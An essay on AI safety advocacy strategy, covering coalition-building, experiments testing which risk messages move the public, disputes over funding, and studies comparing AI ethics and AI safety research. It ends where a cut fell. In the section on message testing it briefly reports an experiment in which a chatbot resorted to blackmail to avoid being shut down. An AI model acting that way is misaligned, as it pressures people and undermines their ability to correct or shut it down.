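Leicht would prefer a set of narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency. He names Encode as a great example and likes how it paired its youth brand with legislation against child sexual abuse material. But Encode published a 22-point plan, which makes it an odd example of a narrow group, and it fits less well now that Revanur talks about building power for AI safety. Leicht thinks narrow groups are useful partly because people don't identify them mainly with AI safety, so a scandal in one does less damage to the others. Other people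 in AI safety would object that this hides the main demand.

### What to say first

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* uses the protest as an example of what happens when a movement's members talk mainly to each other, and argues that everyday concerns may be the way to get the risk of extinction onto the agenda at all.

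John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. The article describes an imagined family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. One child spends hours on ChatGPT, and nobody knows what for, while another wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman would take up all of these worries, which people can have without ever having heard of superintelligence.

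Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls such worries symptoms. He sees the disease as an unaccountable set of billionaires trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies. This is a good slogan for a coalition, but it changes what the problem is. If the problem is unaccountable billionaires, a superintelligence owned by an elected government would solve it. Anyone who thinks nobody knows how to control such a system would be just as frightened of the government's version. McCoy's slogan could therefore attract many people to the movement but lead them to believe something its founders don't.

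The opposite risk is that a campaign that leads with extinction attracts nobody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that direct talk of extinction won't build the civil society movement that AI policy needs. A technology founder new to AI safety argued something similar on a forum for effective altruists in 2026, citing in part survey evidence about which harms move people to act. The founder accepts the catastrophic risk and supports briefing politicians about it, but wouldn't open with extinction when speaking to the public.

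The founder's proposed path begins with a parent who worries about a child's AI companion. The parent asks why the company can't simply make it safe, learns that nobody can reliably control how these systems behave, and may then wonder what this means for more powerful ones. The precedent is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. His campaign concerned one platform and one kind of harm, but the Online Safety Act that followed set up a system of oversight that ministers have kept extending. Under the founder's plan, the public would make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts would write the rules. The founder concedes that no one has yet shown that a narrow case like this can lead to rules for frontier models.

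One reader replied to the post that extinction risk was massively overblown, and that they would never join a movement devoted to it but would join one that cared about visible harms. This reply supports both sides of the argument. A broad campaign would gain a member whom a narrow one would lose, but that member would vote to drop the demand about extinction.

ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit, refuses to make this trade. It says it tells lawmakers about the risk of extinction from superintelligence "without mincing words", and it wants countries to ban the development of such systems. Its staff began in December 2024 by writing to British politicians who had never heard of them. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and about half of the British lawmakers they met had since backed the campaign.

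Gabriel Alfour, who devised this plan, explained his reasoning in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. Experts had advised him to focus on "current issues" because politicians couldn't bear to hear about extinction. "They were wrong," he wrote. In his experience, persuading lawmakers is the easiest step because they already want to stay alive. The hard part is getting their attention and informing them, since most haven't heard of the danger. He thinks organisations that believe in the risk but avoid mentioning it have wasted a decade, and that many people would consider their silence dishonest.

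His evidence was that 112 British lawmakers had backed the campaign and that the House of Lords had held two debates in January 2026. A critic who checked the list found only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on it. Of the five the critic looked up, one had given a speech about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Another commenter argued that signing is easy for a politician, so information may be enough to get a signature, but a law that stops companies from making money will take persuasion.

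The experts had predicted that politicians would not listen, but more than a hundred did, so Alfour was right on that point. The critics were also right that this doesn't show that the method produces laws, or that it works better than the research and testing Alfour disparaged.

ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes before it had the money to focus on superintelligence. A reader called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. Such suspicion seriously hurts any group that started with a fear of extinction and then took up present harms, because a deepfake victim may reasonably ask whether the campaigners care about her case or are only using it. Encode is in a much better position because it worked on bail algorithms for years before Revanur worried about extinction.

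### Revanur's replies

Revanur told Qureshi that the concern about a lowest common denominator was fair. Her main answer was that people with very different goals unite against a common enemy more easily than they agree on an aim. Preemption is such an enemy, and defeating it also preserves state laws on frontier models, so it is a reasonable target for the coalition.

Opponents can try to split the coalition by offering one ally what it wants. For example, Congress could offer strong protection for children in exchange for a ban on state rules about frontier models, and the mothers would have to decide whether to accept. Revanur says that supporters of preemption have been too divided to produce a framework that would make anyone "peel" away. Their division has protected the coalition so far, but they may yet agree on an offer.

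She also said that Encode keeps clear internal limits on what it will support. When a partner asks it to back a child-safety bill, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks how the bill would affect free speech. This reduces the danger that allies will draw Encode into supporting bad laws, but it doesn't ensure that the bills it backs address catastrophic risk, because the limit she describes protects the First Amendment. She might answer that they don't need to, because Encode has several goals and a law that protects only children still serves one of them. Encode looks for candidates who will champion action on catastrophic risk and also have ambitious plans for job loss and children's safety, a combination she finds rare.

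Revanur emphasizes trust most. The current fight over preemption is Encode's third, and a colleague runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies. An ally who dislikes a line in a bill can call Encode to ask about it, and is often persuaded. Trust is her best answer to the problem of the lowest common denominator, because it lets the coalition support provisions that some members would never have asked for. But an ally who accepts a clause on frontier models because they trust Encode may not fight for it when a legislator offers to pass everything else.

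None of these replies deals with the loss of meaning. Her preference for letting allies speak for themselves may help a little. She doesn't want to put words in the mouths of bereaved mothers or claim to be "the voice of the people", whereas AI 2030 was meant to represent millions. If the mothers talk about chatbots in their own name, Encode is free to talk about loss of control in its own. Whether it does depends on what its staff are willing to say in public. The word "existential" in the September 2026 letter was a bigger change in this respect than anything she told Qureshi.

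Later in the interview, Revanur described a difficulty that both she and her coalition face. An advocate has to be a "soldier", who builds relationships and finds the message that will move each audience. She can become very good at delivering a message without ever asking whether she believes it. AI safety circles reward the "scout", who wants to know what is true and will question a casual remark as closely as a major claim. Revanur thinks that getting better at one role tends to make people worse at the other, and that the scout's care doesn't by itself make anything happen.

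A soldier, who argues to win, has more opportunities to go wrong in a combined campaign because each audience wants to hear something different. The soldier can tell AI safety donors that a law on companion chatbots is a step towards controlling superintelligence, and tell parents that it is about their children. A scout, who tries to find out what is true, has to ask whether the law really is such a step. If the law fails to protect children, further injuries and parents' complaints will eventually make that obvious, but no such evidence will correct a false belief that it has reduced the chance of extinction.

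Revanur credits the scout's habit with changing her mind about catastrophic risk when she was a college student with a volunteer organisation. If the evidence now supported a different policy, she would also have to explain the change to hundreds of allies who had trusted her about the old one.

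## What audiences do with the two messages

Advocates who talk to donors about superintelligence and to parents about chatbots are guessing how each audience will react. Since 2024, political scientists and campaign groups have run experiments to test such guesses. Most of these experiments compare messages about present harms with messages about catastrophic risk, so they are more useful for learning which message works better than for learning what happens when a campaign uses both.

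### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

One version of the distraction claim is that individuals who read that AI may end humanity will worry less about biased software. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

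Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present harms such as bias, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep tone and political slant consistent across the groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed each rating. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

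| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

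Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably make people less concerned about present harms, and in February they made people more concerned. Perhaps people who have just read that AI is powerful find all of its dangers more believable.

The only result in favour of the distraction claim is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment showed a small rise, so the drop was probably due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi call the results mixed and report no consistent evidence of distraction, but they say more firmly in their title and discussion that warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about present harms.

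Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but, strangely, rated their impact about equally. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks and found a different pattern. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than the others but much more damaging. The rating scale may explain some of the difference, because someone who has already rated mass unemployment nine out of ten can rate an existential catastrophe only one point higher.

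The experiments have other limits. No group read about both dangers together. Participants saw the headlines only once, whereas real campaigns repeat their message for months, and they read news items rather than appeals for support. They could also rate themselves very worried about every danger, while a voter or a senator sometimes has to choose among them.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". His results remove one objection to combining the two messages, since people can evidently hear about extinction without forgetting about bias. But the results don't show that a campaign gains anything by mentioning both.

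### Which messages make people act

Campaigners care less about what worries people than about what makes them sign a petition or call a senator. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by the foundation's Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors, describes 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

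The researchers used *maximum difference scaling*. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, and from the answers the researchers could work out how compelling each message was relative to the rest.

Messages about jobs did best. The three messages about children also did very well, with about equal results. Of the two catastrophic risks, weapons of mass destruction had a middling result and existential risk came last. AI 2030 had already used the weapons message 17 months earlier; it describes biological weapons and never uses the word "extinction". However, the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, who are not a youth group's most obvious supporters.

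Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but one of their own results makes that doubtful. A mental health message about an AI therapist that made the user doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the result for the whole theme. Participants picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one bad slogan can greatly lower a theme's result, and the extinction messages may have included one too.

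The method also requires people who find all 18 messages unconvincing to call some of them the most compelling. There was no control group to show whether any message would produce more petition signatures than no message at all.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 people in March 2026. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the group says it tested 11 arguments. Those about AI's environmental effects best predicted willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last. The technology founder who argued on an effective altruism forum against opening with extinction gives scores from the trial: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These index scores show the order of the arguments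 and the gaps between them, but not how many people each argument moved. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) attributes a different finding to the same group, that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern. Both findings can be true if people fear one issue most but are more willing to act on another. A resident can attend a council meeting about a data centre, but there is no local meeting about autonomous drones. *Monthly contestation updates* assumes that the issue causing the most concern will also produce the most protest, but the low rank of job losses in the trial is a reason to doubt that.

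The message about jobs did best in the American test and much worse in the British one. The tests differed in country and method, but the competing messages probably mattered too, because Seismic had no environmental message that could outperform the one about jobs. Another possible reason is that people in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they seldom saw the problem as political.

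Warnings about jobs don't always increase worry, either. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants read that experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions, with different dates for different groups. Only the prediction for 2060 significantly raised worry about losing work. The researchers suggested that people found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If the same is true of extinction, campaigners who say it could happen within ten years may convince fewer people than those who give no date. Nobody seems to have tested this.

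Trippenbach and colleagues explain the extinction message's poor result with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with information that relates to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The third idea is also in some tension with a survey of 16 concerns by the website Clearer Thinking. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Participants' top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

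How a campaigner tells a story may matter as much as its subject. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only invented story in the set, and the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk about catastrophic risk in public, but extinction is far larger in scale than one poisoning and has no single victim to build a story around.

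People can give extinction a low score and still care about preventing it. In the five studies behind *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which included 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing human extinction. People can support that goal without being willing to give their own time to it. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%.

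Legislators may also react differently from voters. ControlAI opens with extinction when it recruits British lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares this work with eight other British campaigns. The analysts judged further funding for ControlAI to be among the most cost-effective choices for donors who take the risk seriously. A group could reasonably talk to a member of parliament about extinction and to a town meeting about children's chatbots, provided it would be happy for each audience to hear the other speech.

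### A disputed trend, and data from before September 2026

The same founder reported in the forum post that the Seismic Foundation had found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about extinction.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) rests on a June 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. That survey can't show a two-year fall by itself. The 67% would have to come from an earlier poll, and the comparison works only if both polls asked similar people the same question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published that November, Seismic's own staff instead wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%, and cited a British government survey from 2023 alongside their own.

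The two figures may differ because the 36% counts people who picked loss of control from a list of worries, while the 60% counts people who said yes when asked whether it concerned them. Yes-or-no questions nearly always produce higher numbers. Until someone compares answers to the same question, campaigners have no good reason to believe that extinction talk has either halved concern or kept it up.

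Other findings from 2025 may be out of date. Seismic found that people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A year later, Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). AI no longer looks like a minor issue, though the two polls can't measure how much concern has grown because they covered different countries and asked different questions.

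All of the message tests came before the surge of attention in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral that month, two months after more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about pacing development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed the researcher's warning and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. The participants in 2024 had instead read headlines rewritten by ChatGPT. A warning from a named employee who gives a probability might persuade more people. It might also persuade fewer, because people who have heard a warning all month have already reacted to it.

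### Younger audiences

Seismic's test is the most useful one for youth groups because it gives results by age. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This contradicts the abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The gap between fourth and sixth place could be noise, because the sample included only about 125 people in that age group if it resembled the American adult population. It included no high school students, who make up much of the membership of these campaigns. Still, if young adults do mind extinction talk less, a youth group that tests its speeches on its own members will get a misleadingly warm response. People over 65, who vote in large numbers, reacted most strongly to messages about children and jobs.

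In Seismic's European and American survey, 60% of students feared that they would struggle to find a job in a world with AI. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports similar fears in Britain, mainly about entry-level jobs. The youth-led agenda of October 2026 leaves jobs out of its four goals, although they are among the subjects young people worry about most.

On a question closer to catastrophic risk, Gallup found that Americans under 40 were more likely than older people to expect AI to make national security risks worse. The gap was widest between those aged 18 to 29 and those over 65. This suggests younger audiences would listen to warnings about AI and weapons, although in Seismic's test such messages did best with the oldest participants. Both findings can be right, because a young person may expect AI to make war more dangerous and still find another message a better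 reason to sign a petition.

### The missing test of a combined message

None of these experiments tested a message that combined a present harm with a catastrophic risk, as AI 2030 does. There is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to such a message.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters' estimates of the likelihood of misuse correlated with their estimates of geopolitical risks, which in turn correlated with their estimates of catastrophic risks. Experts' estimates of these risks were less closely related. The public may therefore be readier than specialists to accept a document that moves from fake recordings to biological weapons in a few paragraphs. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and present dangers formed two distinct groups, but this is compatible with the voters' pattern, since people can tell two problems apart and still worry about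 both.

The London march of February 2026 was a rough test of combining the two messages. The founder used its turnout of 300 as evidence that extinction doesn't mobilise people, and contrasted it with the 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. But marching takes far more time than signing a petition. PauseAI UK also says that it and Pull the Plug, the group concerned with existing harms, were present in equal numbers, so the turnout is weak evidence about extinction as a message on its own. The march was much bigger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from the alliance and how much from another half year of news about AI.

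Testing the dilution claim properly wouldn't be difficult. One group would read about a chatbot that harmed a child, another about loss of control, a third about both as parts of one problem, and a fourth about neither. Researchers would then describe several bills and ask which one Congress should pass first. If the dilution claim is right, people who read the combined text will choose the child-safety bill and leave frontier models for later. If they chose the frontier bill as often as people who had read only about loss of control, the claim would look much weaker. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

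### The charge that campaigners pick whichever fear works

Opponents of regulation have noticed the message tests too. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticised such testing in a letter to its readers, Ng (2026), *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI".

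Ng cites a large study by an unnamed British group. He reports that messages about extinction failed while those about warfare and the environment did better, which matches Social Change Lab's results. He also says that harm to children motivates people. That sounds more like Seismic's test, because the British trial didn't cover children's use of AI companions, according to the founder. Ng may have been describing two studies as one.

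He fears this will lead to bad laws. He says oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear energy, which held back nuclear plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks exaggerated fears about data centres and jobs could do similar damage, and that one state's bad law could slow AI development everywhere. He therefore supports preemption, the policy the youth groups and their allies have worked hardest to stop.

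Writing by people who test messages supports part of his charge. Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" in the AI safety movement. The group proposed to find out which harms would get people to sign petitions or join campaigns, and offered to advise at least two major advocacy organisations on their messages. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, then steering the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophic risk.

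They also note that the publicity around one teenager's suicide leads people to think such deaths more common than they may be, yet they recommend vivid stories of this sort "regardless of how common they may be". A scrupulous campaigner should refuse this advice, because every story in such a campaign could be true and the public would still come away with a false idea of the danger.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* has a cruder example. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views.

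But a group can test a message and still mean it. A health department might compare "protect yourself" with "protect your grandmother" before a vaccination campaign and believe both. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* likewise offers fairness advocates tested ways to talk about bias and the public good. The problem begins when a group professes a concern it doesn't hold, or keeps using a claim after learning that it misleads people. Ng suggests a fair check, which is whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public at the moment.

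Encode does fairly well by that standard. It was campaigning against bail algorithms in 2020, long before anyone ran these tests, and it published AI 2030 in May 2024, before either Seismic or Social Change Lab had results. It has since moved towards the theme that performs worst, most clearly in the coalition letter of September 2026. A group that followed the tests would have led with data centres, jobs and children.

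A cynic could answer that the letter was meant for senators, and that warnings about catastrophic risk may appeal more to Encode's donors than to the public. Assessing that would require knowing who funds Encode.

### Who pays for the warnings

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She says the donors have together put more than $1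 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Sacks added that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

It's reasonable to ask what the $1 billion paid for, but money for studying or reducing a risk doesn't all go to publicity. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, also funded technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors spent the past decade mainly on persuading elite institutions and only recently turned to mass audiences. The newer work includes paid collaborations with popular YouTube channels, one of which brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, and a Future of Life Institute programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month on media projects. The poll comparison proves little, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides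 Moskovitz's funding.

If the donors wanted to make the public afraid of extinction, they had little success. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The experiments support his claim. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and extinction came last in both message tests.

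Ng and Sacks also disagree about whether the extinction campaign worked. Sacks says donors paid for a successful campaign about "Godlike" AI, while Ng says the extinction argument largely failed and campaigners are now looking for replacements. Someone could combine these accounts by arguing that the donors' money now funds the search for new arguments. Even then, campaigners didn't invent the fear of losing work, which Social Change Lab found is the concern people raise most often without being prompted.

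Neither man's charge, as reported, mentions Encode. Encode's main funder in 2023 was the Omidyar Network, which is not among the donors that Roytburg lists from Weiss-Blatt's research. One donor on that list, Tallinn, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the licensing letter with Encode that October, but writing a letter together isn't evidence of a grant. The 2023 information can't rule out the cynic's theory either, because it predates most of Encode's work on frontier models. A grant followed by a change in the group's demands would be better evidence. Without that, a donor who shares a campaign's interests could have bought its opinions or already agreed with them. Adelstein pointed out that it is no argument against a risk that some wealthy people take it seriously.

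Political spending can hurt a combined campaign even if it changes nobody's opinion. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that spending by the opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, in the Trump administration's case, to push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. An official who sees Encode as a group of "doomers" may not listen to its concerns about bail algorithms.

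## Whether the two camps have drawn closer

Since 2023, Encode has acted on the belief that people from AI ethics and AI safety can work together. If they are doing so, they would be expected to sign the same documents and to do things that require more commitment, such as writing papers together, asking for the same laws and attacking each other less in public. Shared signatures are the easiest evidence to find, mostly because signing takes the least effort.

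### The names on AI 2030

AI 2030 had more than 300 signatories about a day after Revanur and colleagues launched it. The signatories include Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face; Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies how automation affects workers. Signatories from AI safety include Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo.

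Of the first four, only Mitchell does research in AI ethics. So the list shows that the platform appealed to human rights advocates and a labour economist, but it is weaker evidence that the two research communities had reconciled.

Mitchell is the most interesting signatory because she had co-written the hostile reply to the pause letter a year earlier. But she could sign AI 2030, most of whose calls concern deception and discrimination, without retracting anything in that reply. Kokotajlo could sign for the sake of the global authority over computing hardware without caring much about political advertising. A signature covers all 22 calls equally, and signatories didn't have to say which ones they would fight for or trade away.

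The launch announcement went further, saying that experts broadly agreed on the risks of AI but had explicitly agreed on few policies, and that AI 2030 would fill this gap. But signing took only a short online form, so the signatures are weak evidence of agreement on the 22 policies.

Two signatories explained why they signed in the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*. Audrey Tang, who had just stepped down as Taiwan's digital minister, endorsed combining the two concerns, praising the group's "comprehensive approach to ethical AI development, focusing on inclusivity and safety". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Centre for Safe AGI in China, saw the goals when friends shared them on social media. He said that young people should be heard, which would be a reason to support almost any document written by students, and that he hoped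 for a "safety-first approach".

Revanur and colleagues display thirty signatories on the platform's front page. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute isn't among them, although the launch announcement says he signed, so little can be inferred from who is missing.

Some of Encode's alliances involve more work than filling in a form. Encode Justice chapters in North Carolina, Oregon and Georgia have joined a network of local groups run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online. EFF's profile of the North Carolina chapter mentions "the loss of human control over increasingly powerful systems" among Encode Justice's concerns, but the chapter works mostly on surveillance. Its members lobbied the council of Cary, a town near Raleigh, to adopt a model bill on police surveillance from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They also collected students'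 accounts of surveillance in schools and planned campaigns on facial recognition and the surveillance of immigrants.

This is real cooperation, but between a civil liberties group and students who already shared its concerns. It shows that EFF is willing to work with an ally who also worries about loss of control, though nobody in the alliance had to act on that worry.

### Two research literatures

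Joint academic papers are a tougher test, since they can take months and their authors have to agree on what they say. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers to see how AI ethics and AI safety research relate to each other. The ethics papers are all those from the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018. The safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, plus papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The full set ends in July 2025.

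To compare subjects, one of the two authors first went through the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories from lists of risks and remedies. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, badly designed benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data, and malicious use, but they often have different aims for the same research. For example, ethics researchers study whether rejected applicants can act on the explanations they get, while safety researchers look inside a model to monitor and control it.

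Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics papers deal with facial recognition, or with people who can't appeal against an automated decision. Self-improving systems and collusion between AI systems come up almost only in the safety papers. Still, the safety literature is more practical than its reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a vast amount of safety work on practical problems with current systems.

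Researchers in the two fields can work on the same problem without reading each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted 3 and 4 as high, which gives four types of paper according to whether each score is high or low.

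| Type | Engagement | Combination | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Only 163 papers fall outside the first row, and 59 of those connect the two fields. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing ethics researchers' views on them, which a critical ethics researcher might see as polite but uninterested.

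The 95% figure probably exaggerates the hostility between the two camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper's score doesn't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about fair mortgage lending that never mentions superintelligence goes into the first row whether its author is hostile to AI safety or was just writing about a different subject.

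The scoring is also less certain than its decimals make it look. The two authors checked 272 of the model's decisions. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where those reasons persuaded them, so the higher figures don't come from a fully independent check.

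They also checked only 100 of the roughly 3,370 papers labelled disengaged. If the model had wrongly given 2% of those papers that label, it would have missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found. A sample of 100 would have about a one-in-eight chance of including none of them.

Papers that engage closely with the other field, whether friendly or hostile, are often about values. Roughly a third deal with moral reasoning and about a third with teaching a model what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers for each topic. This makes sense, because a safety researcher with a method for teaching values needs to know whose values to teach. But none of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover.

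Independent audits are the remedy campaigners most often offer to both sides. The most awkward result for them is that questions about public oversight and who has the power to enforce it come up in only one of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics, compared with 13 of the 38 from AI safety. These numbers are small. Ethics researchers have also written plenty about audits elsewhere, so they may just not think of audits as something to discuss with AI safety researchers.

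Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend five subjects for joint work:

- what a test can and can't prove about an AI system
- how one field's safeguards interfere with the other's
- how to govern openly released models
- how many AI systems behave together
- how public oversight could restrain races between developers

Neither field alone can solve problems such as interference between safeguards. For example, filters that make a language model less toxic have also made it worse at handling language about marginalised groups.

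Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately don't recommend merging the two communities, which have different funders and priorities. They think separate lines of research may be worth keeping. Kasirzadeh isn't a neutral observer, since she had already argued in 2024 that strictly separating social and existential risks was unsound, and she works at Google DeepMind. But their restraint makes the proposal more believable, because a fairness researcher can help design a better test without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

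A second study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examined co-authorship. The researchers searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

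Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate generally, with a few prolific people working with many others. Better evidence of a partial divide is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other in five steps through their co-authors, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

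More hopefully, their data also show that just over half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Matching keywords is weak evidence, but it suggests that many researchers aren't loyal to either camp.

Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that test a model for both fairness and resistance to attack, research that uses both fields' methods, and conferences with mixed review panels. They praise the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for including both "safe" and "ethical" in its name, but note that its call for papers still sorts the two subjects into separate tracks.

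The main figures in both studies combine several years of papers, so they don't show whether the two camps are drawing closer. Both collections also end in 2025, before the broadest joint statement so far.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

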